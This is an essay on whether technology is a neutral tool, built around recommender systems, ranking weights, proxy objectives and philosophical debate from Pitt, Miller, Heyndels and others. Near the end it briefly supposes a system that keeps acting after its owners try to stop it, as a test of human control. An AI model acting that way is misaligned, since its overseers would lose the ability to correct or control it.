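# Is technology a neutral tool? Recommender systems and objectives their operators never chose

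## What a recommender does and what "never chose" can mean

According to the neutral-tool argument, technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and the danger lies in the people who operate or use it. Most readers will know the argument from the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do." Heyndels (2023) had trouble finding explicit defenses of it in philosophy, and gave as the one clear exception a 2014 article by Joseph Pitt that takes its title from the slogan.

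The argument that technology is a neutral tool fits a recommender less well than it fits a gun, which does nothing until somebody aims it. Recommenders are programs that choose and order what users see, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube or the products on an online shop's front page, often when the user hasn't searched for anything. Nobody at the company picks the items for each user. The software estimates from past behavior which items will do best on some measure, and shows those.

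Recommenders are also a good place to test the argument, because much about them is public. We know who runs them (Google runs YouTube's, Meta runs Facebook's), so if the danger lies in people, we can say which people. Each system has a written objective, a formula in its code for the number it should increase, so we can compare what the operator asked for with what happened. Operators mostly keep the details private, though X published its ranking code in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* (2026). Researchers have studied these systems for well over a decade. The literature that Li and Gao (2026) review in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* includes a 2009 simulation of how recommenders change what shops sell, and later audits of YouTube and field experiments on Facebook.

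The test is imperfect because what spreads on a platform depends on what people post and share as well as on how the software ranks it. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) warn in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that these two influences are hard to separate.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

Stray and colleagues, who include engineers from Meta, Google and Spotify, describe a simplified design that many commercial systems share. It starts with a pool of items, possibly billions, from which moderators and automatic filters have removed anything that breaks the platform's rules. The remaining steps run when someone opens the app.

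In the first step, candidate selection, a fast, rough program cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand items that might suit the user. According to Li and Gao, in the version of X's feed that the company published in 2023, this step gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half from accounts the user already followed.

A slower, more accurate model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions in the documentation of its feed, including liking, replying, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The main input is the user's own history. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), summarizes the calculation as one question: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?"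 *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, compares this to the way actuaries judge a person by the record of people who resemble them.

Narayanan says the ranking model works from patterns in behavioral data and uses very little human knowledge about what makes a good recommendation. Platforms employ psychologists, whose expertise is useful in designing the app's interface, but he says they have not programmed the model with a list of things that hook people.

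The software then combines the predictions into a single score for each post by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results. At X, actions that suggest the user disliked the post, such as blocking or reporting, have negative weights. The software sorts the candidates by score and usually makes some final adjustments, such as moving down the fourth post in a row by the same author. X needs a separate step like this to add variety because its model scores each post without regard to the other candidates.

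Once the feed appears, the platform logs the user's response to each post, or the lack of one. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. The user's latest actions are added to the history from which the model makes its next predictions, and engineers periodically retrain the model on everybody's logged behavior. This creates a feedback loop. The log holds responses only to posts that the system showed, so today's ranking determines what evidence is available for tomorrow's. Some platforms mix in unfamiliar material to find out whether the user likes it, and TikTok does so more than most.

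### One weight, two feeds

Li and Gao draw a useful line through this process. Estimating how a user will react to a post is "a forecasting task", while deciding what each reaction is worth is "a judgment made by the platform". A small invented example shows how much hangs on the judgment. Suppose that a recommender predicts only clicks and replies, that it has two posts to order, and that

score = click + *w* × reply

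where *w* is a weight that somebody at the company types in.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Post A ranks first with a weight of 1, the two posts tie at 0.12 with a weight of 2, and post B ranks first with a weight of 5. The posts, the user and the predictions stay the same, so the order changes only because a person chose a different weight. On a real platform, that choice would reorder a great many feeds at once. Companies do make changes of this size. X cut its weight for replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in the figures it published in August 2026. The probabilities in the table are higher than is typical, since Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms.

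The weight is the most visible choice, but somebody also decided to add the terms together, so enough clicks can make up for a complete lack of replies. With a weight of 5, a post with a 0.25 chance of a click and no chance of a reply still beats post B. Li and Gao, who think this choice matters a good deal, rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran it in a simulation fitted to posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did not narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility sites and posts linking to credible ones, and sometimes widened it. Holding back any post with too few predicted replies and quotes narrowed the gap significantly. A simulation can't show what would happen on the live platform, where authors would adapt, but this one suggests that a design decision that looks like simple arithmetic can affect which posts people read.

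So far this seems to favor the neutral-tool argument, or at least the part of it that attributes outcomes to people. But the employee who set the weight to 5 decided that replies are worth five times as much as clicks, not which posts draw replies, and may not know whether the replies are thanks or insults. Both depend on the users, the people who write the posts, and what the model has learned from the log.

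### Intended, specified and learned objectives

To say what somebody did or didn't choose, it helps to separate three things that the word "objective" can refer to.

The intended objective is what the designers want the system to achieve. For a typical platform, Narayanan lists advertising revenue, users who are happy and come back, and perhaps some civic goals. Hardly anyone writes the full objective down. It would be of little use to the software anyway, because there is no good way to measure how showing a particular post to a user at a particular moment affects revenue or happiness a year later.

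The specified objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune the system to maximize. In the example it is click + *w* × reply. Platforms build theirs mostly from engagement, which is measured activity such as clicks, watch time and shares, because engagement data arrive immediately and for every post. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. Stray and colleagues think that most metrics are proxies, some better than others. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) judges each behavior by how well it indicates that the user values the item, how hard it is for authors to manipulate, and how much error there is in predicting it. A behavior that does well on the first test may do badly on the others, so even a conscientious operator has to compromise.

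The learned objective is whatever quantity the trained system's choices reliably increase. The term doesn't imply that the system has a mind. An engineer can read the specified objective in the code, but people have to infer the learned objective from what the system does, because it results from the many numbers that training has set inside the model. This limits what a company reveals by publishing its code. When X released an earlier version of its current, Grok-based system, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, commented in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code was less transparent than one might assume. The versions before that release had contained explicit preferences that anyone could find by reading the code, but in the released version a trained model controls the selection.

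### Four ways an outcome can be unchosen

"Nobody chose this" can describe at least four situations. They overlap in practice but affect the neutral-tool argument differently.

In its mildest sense, "never chose" describes a side effect of an objective that somebody did choose. A recommender that finds people attractive places to visit may send crowds to a formerly obscure spot and annoy residents who have never used the app. Side effects can also be welcome. Milli and colleagues used data on about 70 million web links to work out which weights would serve Facebook's users best, and found that the same weights would also reduce misinformation, which had not been their aim. Side effects are easy to reconcile with the neutral-tool argument, since people blame a factory's owner rather than the factory for polluting a river, even if the owner didn't want to pollute it. But once an operator has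 measured a side effect and left the system unchanged, "never chose" is no longer quite the right description.

When a proxy departs from the intention, by contrast, the system fails at what its designers wanted. Clickbait is the standard example, since the headline gets the click but the article disappoints the reader. A proxy can also get worse after the operator adopts it. Suppose whoever wrote post A notices that replies now count five times over and adds an insulting last line, which raises the chance of a reply from 0.01 to 0.04. The post's score jumps to 0.30 and it overtakes post B, although nobody likes it any better. Stray and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure changes its meaning once people know that something depends on it, and there are formal results on how far a proxy can lead a system astray. A defender of the neutral-tool argument can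 still point to the person who picked the proxy. But that person's mistake was to measure badly, and they may have had excellent purposes, which counts against the view that good people running the system are protection enough.

A recommender can also achieve its specified objective by means that nobody selected. Some years ago Netflix users complained that the company seemed to be matching film thumbnails to their race, showing Black users a picture of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix answered that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan points out in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that both can be true, since viewing history reflects race to some degree, and personalizing by viewing history can reproduce the category without anyone intending it. He gives a similar explanation for online ads with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. So few people click on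 any ad that if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the ad counts as a success, and the many who recoil from it aren't counted.

In cases like these, optimization finds a way to reach the operator's chosen goal, and the operator may first learn what it is from angry customers. This is a bigger problem for the claim that technology is neutral than a bad proxy is. The best reply is probably that the operator chose a method that finds its own means and should have expected surprises. That seems fair, but it blames people for the kind of machine they used rather than for what they wanted, and the kind of machine shouldn't matter if technology is neutral.

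The last possibility is a learned objective that differs from the specified one. Clear examples in recommenders are harder to find, and the nearest is a known problem that engineers try to correct. People pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so those posts get extra clicks regardless of merit. A model trained on those clicks without a correction will overestimate the posts' appeal and put similar ones at the top again. The engineers asked for the posts users are most likely to click on and reply to, but the system ranks posts partly by their resemblance to those it ranked highly before. The example is mild, but it shows that this kind of unchosen outcome can occur even when a well-meaning operator specifies exactly the right objective, so a careful reading of the formula would not reveal the problem. The blame then falls on those who trained the system, tested it too little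 and released it.

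## The case that technology is neutral and people are the danger

People who think technology is neutral would blame whoever trained and released the system in any case. Few of them argue for the view, because it strikes them as obvious. Heyndels collects some examples. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which "doesn't care" whether you build a house with it or crush someone's skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that people invented GPS to launch nuclear missiles and now use it to deliver pizzas. These examples show that some things have both good and bad uses, which leaves open whether anything people make could have a moral character. Joseph Pitt's 2014 article argues that nothing could.

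### Pitt's argument

Pitt denies that a made thing can contain a value, such as fairness or racism, over and above the values of the people who make and use it. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the reasoning like this:

1. If an artifact embodies a value in any non-trivial sense, we must be able to identify that value empirically from the artifact.
2. We can't identify values empirically from artifacts.
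3. So artifacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who dislikes it has to reject a premise.

Pitt doesn't explicitly defend the first premise, but Miller finds support for it in Pitt's pragmatism, which holds that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it makes a practical difference. If nobody could detect the racism in a bridge, calling the bridge racist adds nothing to calling its builder racist. Pitt's definition of a value also supports the premise. A value is "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or group, and it motivates them to act. A bridge can't have values in this sense because it can't endorse anything or act on an endorsement.

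Pitt defends the second premise by challenging a famous example. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses had the overpasses on the Long Island parkways built too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. (Historians dispute the story.) Pitt imagines looking at the engineering drawings and writes, "Please point to the place where we see the value." If someone points to the figure for the clearance, Pitt wants to know what principle makes it a human value when another figure, such as the depth of the roadbed, is just a measurement. He also asks whether values have colors and how much they weigh, since all he sees when he inspects the real road is bricks, stones and pavement.

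If we learned that Moses had chosen the height of his overpasses purely to save money, many of us would change our minds about the overpasses, even though they would be physically the same. This suggests that we were judging Moses.

Pitt also observes that people find different values in the same object. Virginia Tech's football stadium means prestige to the university's president, a step toward a professional career to the players, and all that is good about the university to the students. If the stadium contained values, we would have to decide whose they were, so it seems simpler to say that the values belong to these people and not to the stadium.

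Critics have disputed both premises. Miller argues that Pitt's definition settles the matter in advance, because an endorsement isn't something a physical object could contain. Even if Pitt is right, his conclusion is much too weak to support the slogan about guns.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who use the slogan usually run together three claims, which are easier to discuss with names:

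- The no-values claim: technology carries no values of its own.
- The tracing claim: every harm done with technology traces back to some person's choice.
- The policy claim: we should therefore act on people and on how they use technology, and leave the technology alone.

Pitt's two premises support only the no-values claim, but it is easy to move from that claim to the others. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* describes how the National Rifle Association goes from the idea that guns are innocent means to the demand for no gun control. Engineers have their own version of this reasoning. According to an essay published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, the neutrality thesis seems to absolve inventors of responsibility for the ill effects of their creations and also suggests a general policy of free and open innovation.

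None of these steps is automatic. A volcano has no values, and nobody chooses its eruptions. Technology can do harm in much the same way. If a bridge collapsed and killed people because of a kind of metal fatigue that no engineer of its day knew about, we could accept that technology has no values and still find no choice that explains the deaths, except the choice to build the bridge.

The tracing claim can also be true where the no-values claim is false. If Winner was right about Moses, the harm traces clearly to one man's decision. Winner's followers don't deny this, because they think Moses's decision is how the racism got into the overpasses.

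Deciding whether technology is neutral doesn't settle policy, which depends on which measures reduce harm and what drawbacks they have. Someone can believe that a bomb has no values and that the bomber alone is to blame, and still want plutonium locked up because that works better than reasoning with bombers. Someone else can think guns are thoroughly value-laden and oppose a ban because the police couldn't enforce it. With recommenders, it isn't even clear what leaving the technology alone would mean, because a law that made a company lower a weight in its ranking formula would act on both the company and the formula.

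### Neutral but not irrelevant

The more careful defenders of neutrality accept that tools can make a moral difference. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) distinguish a strong and a weak version of the thesis. Under the strong version, artifacts are never moral agents, are never morally responsible for their effects, and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. They think the last claim is false. Their weak version keeps the first two but allows that an artifact can change whether what somebody did was wrong.

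In one thought experiment, a terrorist presses a red button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. In the first case, the suitcase contains an atomic bomb and the ten million die. In the second, it contains no bomb and nothing happens. The terrorist's intention and movement are the same in both cases, yet anyone who gives consequences some moral weight will judge the two acts differently, and the only difference between them is an artifact, the bomb.

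Peterson and Spahn deny that artifacts act. They are responding to the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that moral agency is spread over people and their technologies, partly because technologies influence how people behave. Peterson and Spahn accept that technologies have this influence, that it may be impossible to foresee, and that people come to use technologies in ways their designers didn't intend. The telephone, they say, began as a device for the hard of hearing. But they argue that a path through an Alpine valley also guides people's steps, and nobody credits a path with intentions. In their view, the active party is whoever decided to make or sell the technology.

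Defenders of neutrality also argue that changing people's options isn't special to technology, since a storm or a new volcanic island changes the options of someone sailing from Syracuse to Athens. This is their reply to philosophers who locate the moral importance of technology in the options it opens up, as when mobile phones give people a reason to keep in touch with distant relatives. They also worry that if we get used to moralizing about bombs and poison gas, we may pay too little attention to the people who used them.

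The weak thesis suits recommenders much better than the strong one. Under it, we can say that typing a 5 in place of a 1 is a more serious act at a company with a billion users than in a classroom exercise, although the keystroke is the same. But it makes the advice to "look at the people" harder to follow, because you have to look inside the machine to find out what they are doing. Peterson and Spahn's terrorist at least believes he knows what is in the suitcase, whereas an employee may raise the weight for replies when neither he nor anyone else knows which posts will draw them.

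### Code that people own

The best-known application of the argument to AI comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in it. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) writes that AI is an ordinary program, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology." He considers the fear that it will decide to kill us a category error, because AI did not evolve to struggle for survival as animals did. He argues that it has no goals "because it's not alive," and that it will no more come alive than your toaster will. In a milder statement quoted by Fortune (2023), he calls AI just "a technical development."

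One argument, made by Andreessen, is that AI can't have goals because only living things have them. This may well be right if having a goal requires wanting something. But a chess program, which isn't alive and doesn't want your queen, will still take it if you leave it undefended. A recommender's learned objective is a goal in the same sense as the chess program's, and Andreessen's argument doesn't rule out goals of that kind.

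His other argument, that people own and control AI, matters more. Ownership is easy to establish, but it is poor evidence of control, which has to be checked separately for each system.

The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, pointed out an inconsistency in it. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, but when he discusses the risks, he describes AI as only math and code. If being only code rules out malice, it should also rule out compassion.

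Andreessen also opposes new restrictions on AI, but much of his argument would be just as strong or weak if AI had goals of its own. It rests on what economists call "Baptists and bootleggers," after the two groups that favored Prohibition in the United States: sincere reformers, and criminals who made a fortune once legal sales stopped. He thinks the big AI companies would likewise use regulation to shut out competitors, much as he thinks the big banks did after 2008.

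More recently, people have tended to state this view in passing. *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* is the title of Galbraith's (2026) commentary on whether AI companies should have to handle the risks they warn about. In a 2025 interview with Thought Economics, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who had recently left Meta after more than six years running its public affairs, complained that "we keep over-ascribing to technology powers it doesn't really have." He recalled the panics over bicycles, radio and video games, and called AI "a probabilistic machine." A history of false alarms is a reason to be wary of the next one, but it isn't much evidence about recommenders, which, unlike bicycles, select what people read.

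### The user as shopper

Clegg had set out the company's version of the argument in 2021, while he was still at Facebook, in *You and the Algorithm*, which objected to critics who portray users as the playthings of manipulative machines. In the fuller text that SmartCompany republished, he compares the feed to a dinner made by a couple, where one person buys the groceries and the other decides what to cook with them. On Facebook, the user does the shopping by picking friends, pages and groups, and the ranking algorithm does the cooking. He therefore describes the feed as "shaped heavily by your choices and actions." City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* quotes his conclusion that "we need to look at ourselves in the mirror."

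This is partly right, because people do choose whom to follow, and the ranking model learns mainly from what they do. Clegg admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the couple know what goes into the meal while the user can't see the algorithm at work, which is why he wanted Facebook to offer better controls. The comparison also works best for a feed made up of accounts the user follows. In X's 2023 feed, roughly half the candidate posts came from other accounts, which the system chose. The platform also differs from the cook in that advertisers pay it.

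Clegg goes further in his 2025 book, *How to Save the Internet*. According to the publisher's summary (Penguin, 2025), he argues that charges that the companies' algorithms polarize, manipulate and harm are "vastly overstated or simply untrue." In a hostile review, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2025) quotes a list of what Clegg considers the real causes of online anger, including the 2008 financial crash, racism, the pandemic and the debts of the young. She thinks his argument rests on a theory of choice. On this theory, people have attitudes toward their own impulses, and an adult who disapproves of an impulse can refuse to act on it. If adults go on scrolling, we may assume that they endorse it and that the company has merely helped them do what they want. Clegg is as relaxed about adults who prefer the company of AI agents, provided they know that they are dealing with machines. Stock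 objects that, without some account of what makes a life go well, people's considered preferences are no more trustworthy than the impulses they are supposed to restrain.

One can also doubt the assumption without a theory of the good life. Many people keep up habits they disapprove of, and researchers can measure how often that happens with feeds.

Clegg also defends Facebook's motives. In Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, a 2021 interview, he said that the company wants people to be using its products in ten or twenty years and has no reason to give them a "sugar rush" that keeps them online for another ten or twenty minutes. In his book, he accepts that negative emotions may hold people's attention in the short term but denies that they bring people back month after month. Barrett (2025), in *In New Book, Nick Clegg Can't Stop Spinning Meta*, replies that Clegg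 offers no evidence for this distinction, and that advertisers have tolerated a good deal of hatred in return for attention. But even if Clegg is right about what Facebook wants, the company's intended objective doesn't tell us what maximizing the specified one will do.

Andreessen stresses that people own and control the technology, which points to the companies, whereas Clegg shifts the blame to users. The neutral-tool argument accommodates both because it locates the danger in the people who operate *or* use a technology. This makes no difference with a gun, because the same person aims and uses it. A recommender has an operator, who sets the weights but can't foresee each feed, and users, who shape their own feeds but can't see the weights. Each can say that the danger lies in people and mean the other. Clegg still leaves some responsibility with the operator, since he writes in the 2021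 essay that Facebook's "decision makers" set the parameters of the algorithms.

### Somebody kept it running

That concession supports the neutral-tool argument's best reply to cases where a recommender does something nobody asked for, which is that people still wrote the objective, set the weights and kept the system running. Netflix may well not have intended its thumbnails to match viewers' race, but people there had decided to personalize the pictures using viewing history. Employees can also change the weights later, which is why X could cut its weight for replies.

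This reply doesn't require anyone to have wanted the outcome. You are responsible if your dog bites the mail carrier, even though you never wanted it to, and more so if you knew it had bitten someone last week. In the same way, "you kept it running" is a strong charge against a company that has measured a harm and carried on, but a weaker one on the day of the launch.

The reply defends the tracing claim and gives a good account of who should answer for recommender systems, but it gives no reason to think that they are neutral tools like hammers. We hold a dog's owner responsible without supposing that the dog is a neutral tool.

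### What would count against it

To refute Pitt, a critic would have to identify a value by examining an artifact, without relying on what its makers or users think of it. One case would be enough, and it could be imaginary. Heyndels points out that Pitt says technologies *cannot* embody values, which is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't matter whether Winner got his history right. But if a value is by definition somebody's endorsement, no object could pass the test.

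Peterson and Spahn would require an artifact to have intentions. Influencing people's behavior would not be enough, since the Alpine path does that too. They also deny that an artifact's impact is active, in the sense of independent of the designer or inventor who decided to produce or sell it. Taken literally, this is another test that nothing could pass, because even a robot that overpowered its owner would count as passive if somebody had decided to build it.

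Andreessen asks people who fear AI, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" These are good questions to ask about his own claims too. If AI lacks goals because it isn't alive, no behavior could show that it has them. The claim that people control AI is testable, and it would be false of a system that kept doing something after its owners had tried to make it stop. Clegg's picture of the user is also testable. It would count against that picture if many people, on reflection, rejected what their feeds gave them, used the controls the company offers, and kept getting the same thing.

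The claim that harms trace back to human choices must be made more precise before anything could count against it. Peterson and Spahn mention that a few people might assign some of the responsibility for a suicide bombing to Alfred Nobel, for inventing the explosive. If choices that remote count, every harm involving a made thing traces to a choice, and the claim is true but useless. To be worth defending, it has to mean that better people, or the same people with better intentions, would have prevented the harm. A counterexample would then be a recommender that harmed its users even though its operators meant well, chose its objective carefully, tested it as thoroughly as anyone knew how, and would have switched it off if they had known what it was doing.

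## The case that designers' values are built into technology

Unlike Pitt, most philosophers of technology reject neutrality, as Miller notes. They usually argue from examples of things designed for a moral or immoral purpose. The most famous examples are the about two hundred overpasses in Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?"

The evidence that Moses meant his low bridges to keep buses out is thin. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, where it rests on two interviews, one with an engineer whom Moses had supposedly told to build low and one with a regional planner who, almost half a century later, remembered measuring a bridge with his arm. Joerges considers the story untrue and compares its spread among scholars to the children's game of telephone. In one retelling, Winner discovers the bridges himself. Joerges adds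 that this is the only immediately plausible case Winner gives of someone deliberately building a social arrangement into an object. Some of Winner's other cases don't depend on a designer's wishes, such as nuclear power, which he thought incompatible with a democratic society.

A hypothetical racist bridge would work just as well against Pitt, but the dispute is awkward for Winner's followers in another way, because scholars tried to find out whether the overpasses were racist by looking for evidence about Moses, as Pitt would expect. Pitt's critics need a way to find a value in the bridge itself.

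### Reading values off an object

Miller defines value more broadly than Pitt does, as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, according to how much people care about them or how things ought to be. Under his test, an object embodies a value if it has a function that involves the value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

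Some city benches have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The bench passes the test if there is no other good reason for the bars, but there may be one, since bars also help people with bad knees stand up. The overpasses do badly on the test, because saving money would be another reasonable justification for a low bridge. The furnaces in Nazi death camps, an example Miller takes from the philosopher Eric Katz's analysis, pass easily. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster than an ordinary crematorium could, and they mixed the ashes of different people. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that design.

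Pitt's challenge to point to the value is easier to meet with a recommender than with a bridge, because a line of code gives replies a weight of 5. That line is a basis for ranking, which is almost what Miller means by a value. But we can't tell from it what the company cares about. Someone might favor replies because conversation is good for people or because people who are arguing see more ads, and the weight would be 5 either way. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg borrows a distinction between the reason that moves a person to act and the reason that would justify the act. In his example, a politician votes for better benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing home company and stands to profit, but their need for care justifies the vote.

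Sterkenburg assesses Gabbrielle Johnson's argument that learning algorithms can't be free of values even in principle. Data alone never determine which general conclusion to draw from them, so engineers have to add assumptions. They also have to decide how many errors to tolerate. You would accept more errors from a program that recognizes people to switch on an office light than from one that keeps a self-driving car from hitting them. Sterkenburg thinks engineers have more purely intellectual reasons for their designs than Johnson's argument suggests, but he agrees that they can't avoid value judgments altogether. He attributes these judgments to the engineers because he doubts that it is meaningful to speak of an algorithm's choices.

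Pitt could accept nearly all of this. He grants that technology may be value-laden in the trivial sense that people make value judgments when they design it, as they do in every other decision. Miller answers that objects last. A town can stop enforcing a racist rule overnight, but a racist bridge stays as it is. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled people now would mean digging much of it up, although its builders could have made it accessible from the start. Old software can be just as hard to replace. In 2016 the US government still controlled its nuclear arsenal with 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks.

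This argument is good for bridges but weaker for feeds, because operators can change a feed's weights by editing a number. X more than halved its weight for replies this way. After engineers remove a weight, it can still have some influence because they retrain the model on responses to posts it helped select. That influence presumably fades as new data come in.

### What an object is for

Heyndels agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong but thinks Pitt could dismiss Miller's arguments. Miller argues, for example, that a road sign warning of danger embodies safety through its shape and the way it reflects headlights as well as its words, since a sign that was unreadable or flashed enough to distract drivers wouldn't make anyone safer. Heyndels replies that a defender of neutrality can accept all this and still say that the metal itself does not value safety and that drivers supply the meaning.

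Miller had also argued that a value can be present even if someone can't detect it, since a blind woman may admire excellence in archery without being able to recognize a good archer. Heyndels suspects that she could recognize one, perhaps from the way the archer talks about the sport. Even if she couldn't, other people can. Similarly, someone who can't program can't tell from X's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, but a programmer might.

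In Heyndels's view, Pitt went wrong earlier, when he looked at the road and saw only bricks, stones and pavement. Physics can describe their weight and shape, but even a complete physical description of a hammer wouldn't tell you whether it was a good one, because that depends on what hammers are for. Artifacts are things people make for a purpose, so anyone who leaves out their functions and their makers' intentions is describing only matter.

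"Function" can mean two things here. A system function is what a part contributes to a larger whole, as screws help a bookshelf hold books. An aetiological function is an effect that explains why a thing exists or persists. Animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive, and light switches exist because they turn lights on and off. One effect can be a function in both senses. Heyndels divides each kind into intended and unintended functions, which gives four types.

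People intend many aetiological functions. The Dutch built sea dikes to protect themselves from floods, and cities put spikes on benches to keep homeless people from sleeping there. The intention needn't be the inventor's. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel didn't intend dynamite to kill people, but others used it for that. Heyndels counts killing among its functions to the extent that this use explains why dynamite is still around.

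Other aetiological functions are unintended. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity, and this may be a large part of why the tribe keeps totem poles, even if no member has ever thought of it. Football shirts may do something similar for fans. The sociologist Robert Merton called such functions "latent."

System functions can be intentional too, as when engineers combine dikes with canals and pumping stations to control flooding. Heyndels takes an example of an unintended system function from Miller. In 2009 a video showed an HP camera that followed a white woman's face as it moved but not a Black man's. Presumably nobody at HP wanted this, and the failure doesn't explain why HP made the camera, but the camera still contributed to a wider pattern of inequality.

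Researchers discover functions of all these types by ordinary means. Biologists studied Darwin's finches, historians study what planners wanted, and anthropologists study totem poles. Heyndels argues that we can discover values in the same way. If somebody intended a function, we can approve or disapprove of the intention. If most people then use the object as its designer meant, it embodies the corresponding value, such as safety for the dikes or a worse value for the benches. That value may change if people start using the object for something else. An object can also go against a value without anyone intending harm. The camera, for example, goes against fairness by adding to inequality.

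Pitt has replies to both parts of this argument. We discover the intention behind a bench by finding out about the people who ordered it, so he can say that the value belongs to them rather than to the bench. Heyndels would answer that without those people's purposes there is no bench, only wood and steel, and the two may simply be using the word "artifact" differently. The camera is a better case against Pitt, because anyone can test it without knowing what its designers thought. But the test shows only that the camera fails on darker faces. Calling this unfair is a moral judgment, which Pitt would say we bring to the camera.

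Heyndels's notion of a system function is also very broad. He admits that the water bottle on somebody's desk presumably contributes to the global economy.

### A feed that learns from clicks

Heyndels doesn't apply his scheme to a feed that engineers retrain on clicks, but one can try. Suppose that posts insulting political opponents draw a lot of clicks. The model will learn to rank such posts highly, although nobody at the company asked for insults. If the insults stopped drawing clicks, the next few rounds of retraining would lower their ranking. So the insults' effect on readers explains why the model keeps ranking them highly, much as the effect of totem poles on the tribe explains why the poles still exist. The heart may be an even closer comparison, since natural selection and retraining both keep what worked without anyone having to know why.

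Provoking readers is still a function of the recommender system, even though it is only a means to the clicks the company intended. Natural selection similarly favors whatever leaves more descendants, but we say the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood is how hearts helped animals do that.

It is harder to say what has the function. Heyndels is explaining why artifacts exist, and the feed exists because it makes money. The company would keep it even if recipes drew more clicks than insults. The clicks on insults explain why one pattern inside the model survives, but calling that pattern an artifact is a stretch. It may be better to treat it as part of an artifact, like an organ in an animal.

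A pattern can survive retraining without having a function, because the extra clicks that posts get from being at the top of a feed can be enough to keep it going. To establish a function, a researcher would have to show that readers' reactions to the posts sustain the pattern, for instance by placing posts at random and checking whether the insulting ones still draw more clicks.

A latent function also stops being latent when somebody notices it. If the company's analysts find that insults drive clicks and the company leaves the feed unchanged, provoking readers begins to look like an intended use of the feed, just as killing came to look like an intended use of dynamite.

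With those limits, the application seems sound, at least until someone looks. But it fits badly with the idea that designers build their values into what they make. Heyndels could say that the feed goes against a value such as civility, but no designer built a personal liking for insults into it.

### What YouTube invites people to do

Tollon (2021) argues in *Designed to Seduce* that recommenders can influence what people come to value by inviting them to act in certain ways. He draws on the idea of an affordance, a term from ecological psychology for a possibility for action that a thing offers somebody, as a chair offers a place to sit. Designers can make some actions more likely than others by making them inviting. A list of suggested videos beside the one you are watching invites you to click on another, and according to a figure Tollon cites, up to 70% of YouTube watch time comes from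 recommendations.

Tollon concludes that neutrality is untenable, but defenders of the weak thesis, such as Peterson and Spahn, could agree with much of what he says. He goes further than they do when he suggests that technologies may even embody values, and that YouTube's recommender promotes conspiracy videos because of its design. He bases the claim about YouTube on an audit by Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues (2020), *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*. Researchers have since contested the evidence that YouTube steers people toward such material.

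The phrase "by virtue of its design" also leaves out the role of users. A recommender can suggest conspiracy theories because of what people have uploaded and watched, even if its code contains no preference for them. Tollon's point about invitations still holds despite these doubts, because somebody decided to show the viewer another video, whatever its subject.

### Serving an aim faithfully

Phillips-Brown (2024) argues in *Algorithmic neutrality* that we have to ask what an algorithm's aim is to decide whether it is neutral. A health agency that is meant to distribute vaccines to save the most lives isn't neutral if it withholds them from provinces governed by a rival party. Likewise, a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if only relevance affects its rankings. In 2017 the EU fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service over competitors that deserved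 to rank higher. In Phillips-Brown's terms, Google's financial interests had overridden relevance.

He thinks that a search engine can't be perfectly neutral, because relevance has several dimensions and the concept itself doesn't determine how to weigh them. Say a child searches for "hurricane." One page explains at length how hurricanes form and describes an obscure storm. Another barely explains the science but covers Katrina, which more people talk about. Which page should come first depends on how heavily information and popularity are weighted, and that weighting has to be based on some other value.

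Even a random choice can't be neutral in every way. Suppose a newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws lots among the candidates, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws lots between the parties first, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican a one-in-eight chance. The newspaper can't be neutral between candidates and between parties at the same time.

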